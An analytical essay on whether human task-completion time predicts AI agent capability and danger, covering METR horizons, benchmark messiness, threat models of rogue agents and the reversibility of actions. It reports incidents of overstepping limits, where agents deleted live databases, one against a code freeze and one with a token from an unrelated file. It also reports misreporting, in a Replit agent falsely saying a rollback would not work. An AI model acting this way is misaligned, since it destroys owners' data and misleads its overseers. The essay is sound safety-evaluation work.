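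Today's best agents are well past the flat stretch, but there may be another among longer tasks. The longest of the 228 tasks takes people about 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason to assume that the same trend continues beyond that. If difficulty levels off between 30 and 300 hours, a modest improvement could take an agent from week-long jobs to two-month jobs. Safety margins will be larger than they appear if difficulty instead rises more steeply.

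Two curves can give similar horizons but very different chances of success on tasks far beyond them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits results from Project Euler, a collection of maths problems that people usually solve by writing a program, with both METR's curve and one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two fits ranked the models similarly and gave comparable horizons. But for an agent with a two-hour horizon, METR's curve gives about a 7% chance of finishing a forty-hour task, whereas an exponential that halves every two hours gives about one in a million. An evaluator who wants to claim a risk as low as 0.1% has to choose between these curves, and results near the horizon are little help in choosing.

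Errors in the human times can also reduce a margin. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by about as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which could shrink a fourfold margin to 1.7. The growth rate of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so human hours are better for tracking progress than for judging how close an agent is to a limit.

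### Tasks that people and agents find hard for different reasons

The results above all concern software, where human completion time predicts agent success best. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 jobs using ordinary desktop programs and websites. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one job, the agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and react to a new email that arrives halfway through. It also has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

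The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of these jobs. It had scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes about two minutes. Completion on the new benchmark fell almost to zero for the longest jobs, so length clearly matters here too. But 44.4% of the tasks that people found easy were hard for agents, compared with 76.3% of the tasks that people found hard.

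The odds that a task was hard for agents were about four times as high if people found it hard (3.2 to 1) as if they did not (0.8 to 1). The association is real but loose. Nearly a quarter of the tasks that people found hard were not hard for agents.

The agents failed mainly because they forgot constraints the user had stated, missed information that arrived during the job, or guessed when they should have asked, and rarely because they couldn't click the right button or write the code. They also spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. A competent office worker avoids most of these failures without much thought, which may be why avoiding them adds so little to the human time.

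A change can also make a task slower for humans without making it harder for an agent. When METR renamed files in an experiment, human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, while the model's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. Based on the slope that Kwa and colleagues measured, the success rate should have fallen to about 21%. A plausible explanation is that people use file names to find what they need, while an agent can open the files and read them. Chance may account for some of the improvement, but if the extra human time comes from searching or reading, there is little reason to expect the task to be harder for an agent.

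### Different kinds of work

Human time may be a weaker predictor of agent success in cybersecurity, which matters to many threat models. *BRIDGE* also compared its predicted times with how long the first human solvers took on Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. The R² was 0.45, little more than half the figure for the original fit, although 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the real time. The first solvers' times can be a misleading measure of difficulty, because one team may solve a puzzle quickly if it happens to know the right trick.

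In some areas, human time is barely related to whether an agent succeeds. Fithian and Nguyen cite an earlier METR study that found little correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. They also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically useful tasks. In such areas an evaluator can still calculate a horizon, but it won't separate the tasks an agent can do from those it can't.

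Even where human hours rank tasks sensibly, an hour of one kind of work can be much harder for an agent than an hour of another. METR estimates that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work done by looking at a screen, so an agent with a two-hour horizon on code might have a horizon of only one to three minutes on screen work. If a threat model combines both, such as writing malicious software and then working through a bank's website, the total hours can't be meaningfully compared with either horizon.

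Progress has been uneven too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers.

### METR's November 2026 update

The update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original suite, and more open-ended tasks where success is a matter of judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

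The length of task that the best models can complete kept growing on work that a computer can check. According to Faisal, it had reached about a working week and was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. Kwa and colleagues had measured a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and early 2025, which is a little over threefold growth in a year. At the rate Faisal reports, an evaluator's fourfold margin would be gone in about seven months.

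Models did less well on the judgment tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new evaluations for its researchers to use, and the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models had made some progress on designing evaluations. METR described Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it had placed every model "clearly below the bar".

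The difference may come from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks were unsurprising, and welcomed METR's move toward testing such tasks.

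Neither half of the update is very precise. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so "a working week" is partly an expert's opinion of how long the job would take. There are also only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to say how quickly models will improve at them.

Tests on real office work fit the same pattern. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of general capability.

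### The shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also see how agents do on the jobs their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorted researchers' requests by how long a person would probably have taken, and an AI system judged whether the agent had succeeded. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across the time ranges. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

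A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at where agents were still weak. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives its main finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. An average horizon doesn't show this difference between types of task.

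*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses this report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do. According to Faisal, the horizons on real work at 80% success are about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculated that horizons projected from METR's data for the same models would be 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Naam projected a horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest model available on September 1.

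Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favor clear-cut tasks a machine can score, while real work is messier. OpenAI made a similar concession in its November report, writing that its models do worse on jobs from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam's post also responds to three objections from critics:

- Naam's projected horizons start from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and that index may not be the right measure.
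- Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the two companies whose data Naam used.
- Some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible.

The objection about the index is a serious challenge to the estimated size of the gap. Naam estimated the longer horizons in the comparison by converting an index score into hours; METR didn't measure them. A small error in the conversion can become a large one when horizons double every few months. Impossible tasks would matter especially at the 80% level. If a quarter of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon.

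The two sets of hours may also refer to different people. METR's are for newcomers, while OpenAI's may be for a researcher who already knows the project. METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. If the same ratio applies here, OpenAI's 16 minutes would become 80 minutes to almost five hours for a newcomer, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. That could explain much of the disagreement even if both are right about the agents.

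Still, the companies' figures are good evidence that agents are unreliable on everyday research work, and a manager deciding what to delegate should prefer them to METR's chart. They are less reassuring about danger, because an agent that often fails at short jobs can have a better chance at long ones than its poor reliability suggests. Success on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, combined with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, implies that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, with a β of about 0.65 compared with 0.86 in METR's early data. The 50% horizon would be a little over two hours, and the chance of completing a forty-hour task would be about 13%. With METR's steeper curve and the same 50% horizon, that chance would be about 8%. This calculation is rough because the two OpenAI figures may not cover the same set of tasks.

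The kind of work an attack resembles also matters. Someone breaking into a server finds out immediately whether a stolen password works, much as a programmer finds out whether a test passes, so METR's longer horizons may be the better guide for that part of an attack. Avoiding a fraud investigator is closer to the judgment tasks, since the first clear sign of failure may be a frozen account. A rogue agent would have to work without people, but a criminal can step in when an agent gets stuck, as OpenAI's researchers do. In that case, the horizon for an agent working alone understates what the two can do together.

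### Why unexpected success is the error to worry about

In a measure such as R², an agent's failure on a task that looked easy for it counts against the fit just as much as its success on a task that looked too long. Only the unexpected successes threaten the inability argument, because an agent that is worse than its horizon suggests is less useful to a saboteur than the evaluator feared.

Agents have already done better on some long jobs than a simple reading of their measured horizons would have suggested. Cotra noted that by early 2026 they had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. METR's early curve gives an agent with a 12-hour horizon about a 4% chance of completing a 500-hour task. People chose to publicize these successes, and the jobs had precise specifications and many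 ways to check progress, so they don't show that agents can usually do months of work. But one success can be enough to cause harm, and an attacker can choose a job that suits the agent.

Forecasters who know the data well have made the same kind of error. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. In its November update, METR estimated the best models' horizon at about a working week, close to the 40-hour figure, though on a different set of tasks.

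An agent is more likely to succeed unexpectedly when there are several routes to the same harm. On METR's early curve, an agent with a two-hour horizon has about a 12% chance at a 20-hour task. If there were ten different 20-hour ways to attack a company, and the agent's chances on each were independent, there would be about a 73% chance that it could complete at least one. Real routes share steps and obstacles, so assuming independence overstates the danger. But an agent that can do a task usually does it on every attempt, so the attacker would only have to find the right route once.

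An evaluator who argues that an agent is safe because it can't carry out a threat therefore needs to look at the longest tasks the agent has completed, especially those that resemble the threat. For a network attack, the evaluator would test the agent on break-ins of different lengths and give it several routes to try. If the agent completes a break-in that takes a human 20 hours, a two-hour average across software tasks is no longer a reason to think it can't carry out that attack.

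## Whether longer benchmark tasks have more hazardous features

Testing whether longer tasks tend to be more dangerous requires a set of tasks with both human completion times and danger ratings. METR came closest to producing such a set when it labelled its own tasks for features that make real work messier than benchmark work.

Kwa and colleagues wrote 16 yes-or-no questions, which they called messiness factors. Two contractors and a researcher answered them for the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and each yes added a point to a task's messiness score. Longer tasks scored higher, and very few short tasks had high scores. This would be evidence that human completion time predicts danger if messier tasks were also more dangerous, which depends on what the 16 questions cover.

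### The four factors closest to risk

A task gets a point for "irreversible mistake availability" if a fairly weak worker would have more than a 20% chance, in the first half of their time on it, of making a mistake that permanently lowers the score they could achieve. METR defines this worker as someone at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field but no prior knowledge of the task. Because only the effect on the score matters, wasting a guess in a puzzle with limited guesses can count, but emailing a customer's file to a stranger doesn't unless the scoring program checks for it. The 20% threshold also leaves out rare disasters, such as an error that would bankrupt the company but that only one worker in fifty makes.

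A task is "not easily resettable" if the agent would find it difficult to return everything that affects its success to the starting state. In an easily resettable task, the agent can do this without advance planning, possibly by retracing its steps. METR told labellers to assume that the agent had done nothing very obviously bad, such as deleting the whole environment. This assumption makes sense for measuring difficulty, but it excludes actions like the database deletion. The factor also covers only what the agent can undo by itself, and a company with good backups can undo a great deal that the agent can't.

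A task is "resource limited" if it requires a resource that the agent can use only once and can't easily replenish, such as a fixed number of queries to an answer checker. Using that resource wisely must also matter more to success than managing the default limits on time, text and cost. A task earns no point for letting the agent gain resources such as money or access, although scarcity might give the agent a reason to seek more.

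The factor nearest to detectability is "no provided verification mechanisms", which applies if the task gives the agent no way to check its answer or score partway through, so that checking takes non-trivial work. Detectability, however, depends on whether somebody who can correct an error will notice it. An agent updating a shop's website may have no checking tool, but customers will complain within minutes if the checkout stops working. Another agent's drug-dose calculator may pass every test it was given and still misplace a decimal point for a drug that no test covers.

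Most of the other twelve factors are less directly related to danger. They include whether a task comes from real life, whether it has an unusual constraint, and whether the agent has to gather information it wouldn't already have.

### Messier tasks and agents' success

The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

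Agents did worse on messy HCAST tasks than task length predicted. Each additional messiness point was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, so a task with a messiness score of six would have a success rate about 23 percentage points below that of a task of the same length and average messiness. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success rate that length did not (R² = 0.251).

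This is mildly reassuring about harm from agents succeeding at dangerous tasks. If a real attack is messier than a benchmark task, an agent is less likely to complete it than we would predict from human completion time alone. The reassurance may not last, because agents were also improving at messy tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks that take humans under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier group.

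Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. It argues that METR should have made this its main result, because these tasks are closer to real work. However, the messier tasks were also longer, which partly explains the low success rate.

### Why the total score can mislead

METR compared length with the total score but didn't report how each factor relates to length. A twelve-hour task might score four points because it comes from real life, involves a novel situation, requires a search for information and provides no answer checker. Of these, only the missing checker resembles a risk property. The total could therefore rise with length even if irreversible mistakes were no more common in long tasks than in short ones.

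METR could check this using its existing labels for 104 tasks, but the result might not be clear. If the tasks were independent, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.27 at the 5% significance level, and would often miss weaker ones. Many of the tasks are variants of one another, so the effective sample size is smaller.

METR chose messiness factors that it expected to trouble agents, and describes them as "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". It therefore had no reason to include features that make a task more dangerous but no harder. For example, cleaning up a live database is more dangerous than cleaning up a test database, but the commands are the same. Some of METR's factors are also likely to slow people down, because searching for information and checking an answer by hand take time. This choice of factors makes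 some correlation between messiness and length almost inevitable.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, examined each factor separately. Its author had GPT-5.4 explore each HCAST and RE-Bench task from the inside and label it on about 25 factors. One factor was whether mistakes could be damaging or irreversible, and several were about whether the agent could easily check its work. The author then tested whether the factors explained why four recent models did better or worse on a task than expected from its length.

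The results were mostly null. In the main set of factors the author chose in advance, only one was significant in the expected direction: whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. It was barely significant, and on only one of three measures. Kwa and colleagues had warned that adjustments for messiness might work less well for models released much later. The results fit that warning, although the author attributes them mainly to the method and the narrow range of tasks. The post doesn't compare the irreversibility labels with human completion times, even though the tasks have both.

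### Dangerous tasks that never enter the suite

METR labelled none of its one-step tasks, so its labelled data couldn't include dangerous tasks such as a deletion that takes a person ten seconds.

Very few tasks in the suite penalize a single mistake. The main exception is that an agent can't take back an HCAST answer it submits too early. Kwa and colleagues say they mostly avoided such tasks partly to save money on baselines. If an eight-hour task had five points where one person in five makes a mistake that ruins the work, only about a third of people would succeed (0.8^5 = 0.33). Since METR uses only the times of successful attempts, it might have to pay for about 24 hours of work to get one usable time. For a ten-minute task with the same risks, it would have to pay for only about 30 minutes. If cost guides the choice of tasks, long tasks with irreversible mistakes are likely to be dropped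 first.

Other tasks are missing because they would be illegal or harmful to run for real. Researchers can't time experts defrauding a bank, for example. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that most safety benchmarks for agents run in sandboxes, closed test environments where actions have no outside effect. AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks covering crimes such as fraud, and gives agents 104 synthetic tools. If one call to a fake tool stands in for opening a bank account under a false name, it may replace days of real work. The time a person takes on the simulated task would then be a poor guide to how long the real crime takes.

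Leaving out irreversible tasks can hide a link between task length and danger or create one. In an invented example, two companies each give an agent ten jobs that take a person one hour and ten that take ten hours, and raters score the danger of every job from 0 to 10.

| Invented data | Company A, 1-hour jobs | Company A, 10-hour jobs | Company B, 1-hour jobs | Company B, 10-hour jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
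| Irreversible jobs | 1 (danger 9) | 6 (danger 9) | 5 (danger 9) | 2 (danger 9) |
| Reversible jobs | 9 (danger 1) | 4 (danger 1) | 5 (danger 1) | 8 (danger 4) |
| Average danger, all jobs | 1.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Average danger, reversible jobs only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

At Company A, longer jobs are much more dangerous, but an evaluator who tests only the reversible jobs will find no difference. At Company B, long and short jobs are equally dangerous on average, but among the reversible ones the long jobs look four times as dangerous, perhaps because they involve private customer data. An evaluator who has only the bottom row can't work out the row above it. If METR's costs did lead it to exclude long, unforgiving tasks in particular, its suite is more likely to hide a link between length and danger than to create one, but nobody has measured this.

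### Later studies that come close

No published study seems to have scored the same tasks for both human time and hazard and then compared the two.

*OSWORLD 2.0* has most of the data needed to test whether longer tasks have more hazardous features. Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person, and some tasks include checks for harmful side effects, such as leaked passwords or damaged documents. In one run, an agent uploaded a code project successfully but exposed a secret key stored in one of the files. XLANG Lab also looked for unsafe behavior in all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about a third, the agent got around the interface a user would see, for example by forcing a program to close.

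XLANG Lab reports completion rates by how long tasks take humans, but doesn't break down its safety results that way. It has released the tasks and records of the agents' runs, so others could check whether agents misbehave more on longer tasks. That still wouldn't show whether longer tasks are more hazardous, because a task can be dangerous even if neither model did anything wrong on it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how customers use agents in real work. Anthropic's model Claude rated the risk of 998,481 actions by these agents on a scale from 1 (no consequences if the action goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). Claude rated each action separately, and Anthropic couldn't link the actions into whole tasks or say how long a person would have taken. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing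 a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks also take people longer, agents get less supervision on long tasks. That would be a reason to expect more danger from long tasks, but the added danger would come from how people supervise agents and not from the work itself.

Hazard can also change while the task stays almost the same. *OSGuard* (2026) adapts 40 tasks from the original OSWorld into 45 riskier versions by changing only the environment, not the instructions. For example, a careless agent might overwrite a file or edit more than it should, but there is always a safe way to finish. Human completion times probably changed little, so two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in danger. *OSGuard* uses only tasks that the agent could already complete. This helps separate carelessness from inability, but it excludes harder tasks,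 which are often the long ones.

### The study that would settle it

A proper test would start with jobs that people give to agents, ranging from a few seconds to several weeks. A random sample would contain too few dangerous jobs. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its data to be irreversible, so researchers would have to sample about 12,500 actions to find 100 irreversible ones. They could instead oversample hazardous jobs and give each one less weight in the analysis.

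Researchers would time skilled people on safe copies of the jobs, saving the computer's state along the way. If someone made a fatal mistake, they could record it, restore the last saved state and let the person continue. This would avoid much of the cost that discourages evaluators from using unforgiving tasks.

A separate group would rate the danger without seeing the completion times, and would score harm from success and harm from failure separately. The raters would need to look at individual actions as well as whole tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. In those two, the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

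Researchers could rate how irreversible a task's damage is by timing people as they undo it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes 50 tasks in which an agent starts from a harmful situation and has to repair it. Human judges chose the better of two repair attempts, but researchers could also measure how long a skilled person needs for each repair. Each task would then have a recovery time as well as a completion time. For the database deletion without a backup, the completion time is ten seconds and the recovery time is unlimited.

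Even a strong correlation across these jobs might have little to do with length itself, because long jobs differ from short ones in many other ways. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents' failure rates, which statisticians call hazards even when nothing dangerous is involved. Data from many different tasks can't separate changes in the failure rate during a task from differences between tasks. To isolate the effect of length on danger, researchers could build short and long versions of the same job, each with and without a hazard. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a way to automate the hazard part of this, by adding a chosen hazard to a task that researchers have already verified.

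The analysis could use a simple equation:

D = a + b log t + cX

As before, D is danger, t is human completion time and X is what else the evaluator knows about the task. If b is positive when researchers leave X out, longer tasks tend to be more dangerous. If b is still clearly different from zero when they include X, completion time gives the evaluator information about danger that X doesn't. Researchers can't use the equation to test whether serious harm requires a minimum number of hours, because even a large sample could easily miss the one short route that would disprove it. They would instead have to search for the shortest route they could find.

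## Irreversible actions

Deleting a customer database takes an engineer ten seconds whether or not a backup exists, so human completion time can't show whether the records can be restored. Whether the loss counts as irreversible also depends on the definition, and researchers use several that classify real incidents differently.

### What "irreversible" means

METR's label for irreversible mistakes covers only those that permanently lower an agent's score. Research on side effects, which are changes that nobody asked the agent to make, looks instead at whether the agent could return to an earlier state of the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures this with a quantity called reachability:

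R = max_π E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps the agent needs to get back under that policy. E averages over chance events, and the maximum selects the best policy. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes slow recoveries count for less. If a step is an hour and γ is 0.99, a database the agent can restore in 24 hours has a reachability of 0.99^24, or about 0.79, and one it can never restore has a reachability of 0. When γ is 1, R is the best achievable probability of getting back, so a recovery that takes ten years counts as much as one that takes ten seconds.

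Relative reachability compares the states the agent can still reach with those it could reach from a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for a vase the wind would have knocked over anyway. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes a different approach by Eysenbach and colleagues, who train a second policy to return the environment to its starting state and use that policy's expected success to identify irreversible steps.

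Both approaches measure whether the agent itself could undo an action. A cloud provider may hold a backup that the agent can't reach, so the agent's reachability is zero even though the provider restores the data the next day. A loss that is reversible in principle can also be ruinous. A shop could re-enter a year of lost orders from its customers' receipts, but it might go out of business before it finished.

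*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as irreversible if "no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive". It also distinguishes the agent's memory from the outside world. Deleting the last few messages from an agent's conversation erases its record of emailing a customer, but the customer still has the email.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved that state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A backup meets the first requirement, but if a competitor has read a leaked contract, the third is not met.

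Restoring a backup can itself cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file after an agent's edit, they also erased the work a colleague had done since. A procedure that merged the two versions kept the colleague's changes if they were in a separate paragraph, but it couldn't resolve overlapping edits.

For judging danger, it is most useful to define an action as irreversible if people cannot undo its effects in time without excessive expense or effort. The drawback of this definition is that nobody can tell from the action alone whether it is irreversible.

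### The same command with and without a backup

Human completion time measures a whole task, but the irreversible part is usually one short action, such as deleting a table, sending a message, paying an invoice or publishing a page. Moving a company's website to a new host might take an engineer forty hours, and the engineer can still go back until they erase the old server, which takes one minute. An agent could erase the same server during a ten-minute task, so a short completion time doesn't rule out irreversible harm.

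A command that drops a table of orders deletes invented rows in a sandbox, which the tester can replace by starting another sandbox, but on a live system it deletes real customers' orders. The damage depends on what the agent's account can access and which data has backups elsewhere.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, scripted 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting rows in bulk, and ran them on four database systems with no AI involved. Some mistakes don't exist on some systems, which left 80 combinations. With no preparation, 68 of the 80 permanently destroyed protected rows. When the researchers first made the minimum backup that each system's documentation recommends, none did.

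Real recoveries would be messier, because in the test nobody had changed the data between the backup and the mistake. A shop that restores last night's copy loses today's orders unless it has also logged every change since.

Restricting permissions also helped, though less. When the script used an account with restricted rights, the three systems that have user accounts each blocked 62% of the mistakes. They blocked every attempt to drop a table. They didn't block a cleanup meant for test data that the script ran on live data, because the account could delete rows in both.

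Whether an action can be undone can depend on the software. If an engineer drops a table inside a transaction and then rolls the transaction back, PostgreSQL and SQLite restore the table. MySQL and MariaDB commit the drop immediately, so the rollback can't restore it.

Kaya and colleagues also tested small open models on databases with hidden hazards. On Apache Cassandra, agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials, and Cassandra's default snapshots restored all the rows. On MySQL, 66 of 432 trials ended in permanent loss, partly because the researchers had cleared a log that might have allowed recovery. These models are much weaker than commercial agents, so the error rates may not carry over, but the snapshots would work just as well after a stronger model's mistake.

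Restricted permissions sometimes changed only how the agents deleted data. When agents trying to free up disk space were denied permission to drop or truncate a table, some deleted its rows instead. This happened in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

Some undo features also expire. ClickHouse, another database system, lets users recover a dropped table for eight minutes by default, so whether the drop is reversible depends on how soon someone notices it.

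These comparisons show that an evaluator who knows only how long a task takes a person could be wrong about whether its damage would be permanent. Because they all keep the command the same, they can't show whether long tasks lead to permanent loss more often than short ones.

### Whether long projects come with wider permissions

People don't hand out access at random. Someone who wants a typo fixed gives the agent one file. Someone who wants an online shop built and launched gives it the customer database, the payment account and the right to publish. The shop takes weeks, and the work includes many short steps that nobody can take back. If most work is like this, longer tasks will be more dangerous on average even though no irreversible step is itself long. (A longer task also gives an agent more chances to slip, even if its access stays the same.)

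This is the best argument for a link between hours and irreversibility, and companies could test it with their own records. For each job they gave an agent, they would need the estimated human time, the permissions the agent started with, and the number of steps the owner couldn't have undone within, say, a day. If the argument is right, permissions and irreversible steps should both increase with hours. They could then compare jobs with the same permissions to see whether longer jobs have more irreversible steps only because the agent has more access.

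Nobody seems to have published records like these. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy from February 2026 comes closest.

### What Anthropic found about agents in use

Anthropic randomly sampled its 998,481 actions from requests that customers' software sent to Claude in late 2025 and early 2026. Each was a tool call, a single use of a tool such as running a command. Claude rated the risk of each call and also rated the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the two scores for each cluster.

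Claude judged 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

Only a few clusters scored high on both risk and autonomy. Building backdoors to steal the keys to other software averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, although Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests. Other clusters scored relatively high on only one of the two measures. Moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk but only 2.9 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency without supervision averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk.

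The low risk score for trading is odd, since a completed trade is hard to reverse. Claude may have assumed that many of the trades were small or simulated, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether they were real. Either way, the risk score is a poor measure of irreversibility.

Anthropic had Claude score the calls, which made it possible to cover a million of them. But it set no fixed criteria for each level, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. For privacy reasons, its staff couldn't check the scores against the underlying data. When they validated Claude's judgments on other data, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The 73% figure is therefore probably too high.

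Judging irreversibility is harder still, because a tool call may not show whether the customer keeps backups. People find it difficult too. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility and put 21.5% of them in the least reversible class. Sufi then reviewed a sample and agreed with only 75 of 148 labels, rating 67 tools as less reversible than the draft did and six as more. Sufi had mostly approved an AI system's suggestions in batches, so the review doesn't reliably measure human agreement. Still, some of the differences came from real ambiguities, such as who can carry out the recovery and whether an outsider would see the change. The true share of irreversible actions in Anthropic's data could easily be several times 0.8%.

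The share of irreversible actions also depends on the choice to count individual calls. An agent that edits files 500 times and then emails one customer adds 500 harmless calls to the sample and one irreversible call. This pattern is common in software engineering, which accounted for almost half of all calls.

The study offers only indirect support on long projects. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67% compared with 87%), but Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. In Claude Code, its coding agent, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Some of the extra freedom on complex tasks may therefore come from the user's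 habits, and a beginner with an equally long project might watch the agent closely.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of all its stops, 11% were to ask for approval before taking an action. This could offset some of the danger of long tasks if the agent asks before the dangerous steps. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

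Anthropic couldn't link its customers' tool calls into whole tasks, but it can link all the actions in a Claude Code session. So it could check, at least for software work, whether sessions contain more irreversible actions when the work would take a human longer.

### Databases that agents deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted the application's live database. It then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes.

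Typing a command that empties a database would take a person about ten seconds. The agent's false report about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because an owner who believes the data is gone may stop trying to recover it. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

On February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Grigorev managed the site with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers according to a file listing what exists. That file was still on an old laptop, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything. Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to remove the duplicates and copied the file from the old laptop. The agent loaded that file, which also listed the live systems of the course platform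 DataTalks.Club, and ran "terraform destroy", the command for deleting everything the file lists.

Typing those two words takes about five seconds, after roughly an hour of work. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' homework, and all the backups Grigorev could see. AWS found another copy and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, reports that one table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev accepted the blame and still pays AWS about 10% more for the faster support. Fortune (2026) also reported the loss and recovery.

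Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, the deletion was not exactly reversible, because Grigorev needed AWS's help. It was fully reversible under the undiscounted version of reachability if AWS's staff are counted as part of the recovery. Most owners would probably consider it partly reversible.

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. While working on a test system, the agent had a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that this single call also deleted the backups on that volume and led to a 30-hour outage.

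Anyone with the command in front of them could paste it in ten seconds. A newcomer who had to find the token and look up how to delete a volume might need ten or twenty minutes. According to Tom's Hardware, the hosting company, Railway, at first seemed unable to recover the data but then restored it, apparently in full.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Whether a customer could undo the deletion of a volume depended on how they requested it. Customers who used Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

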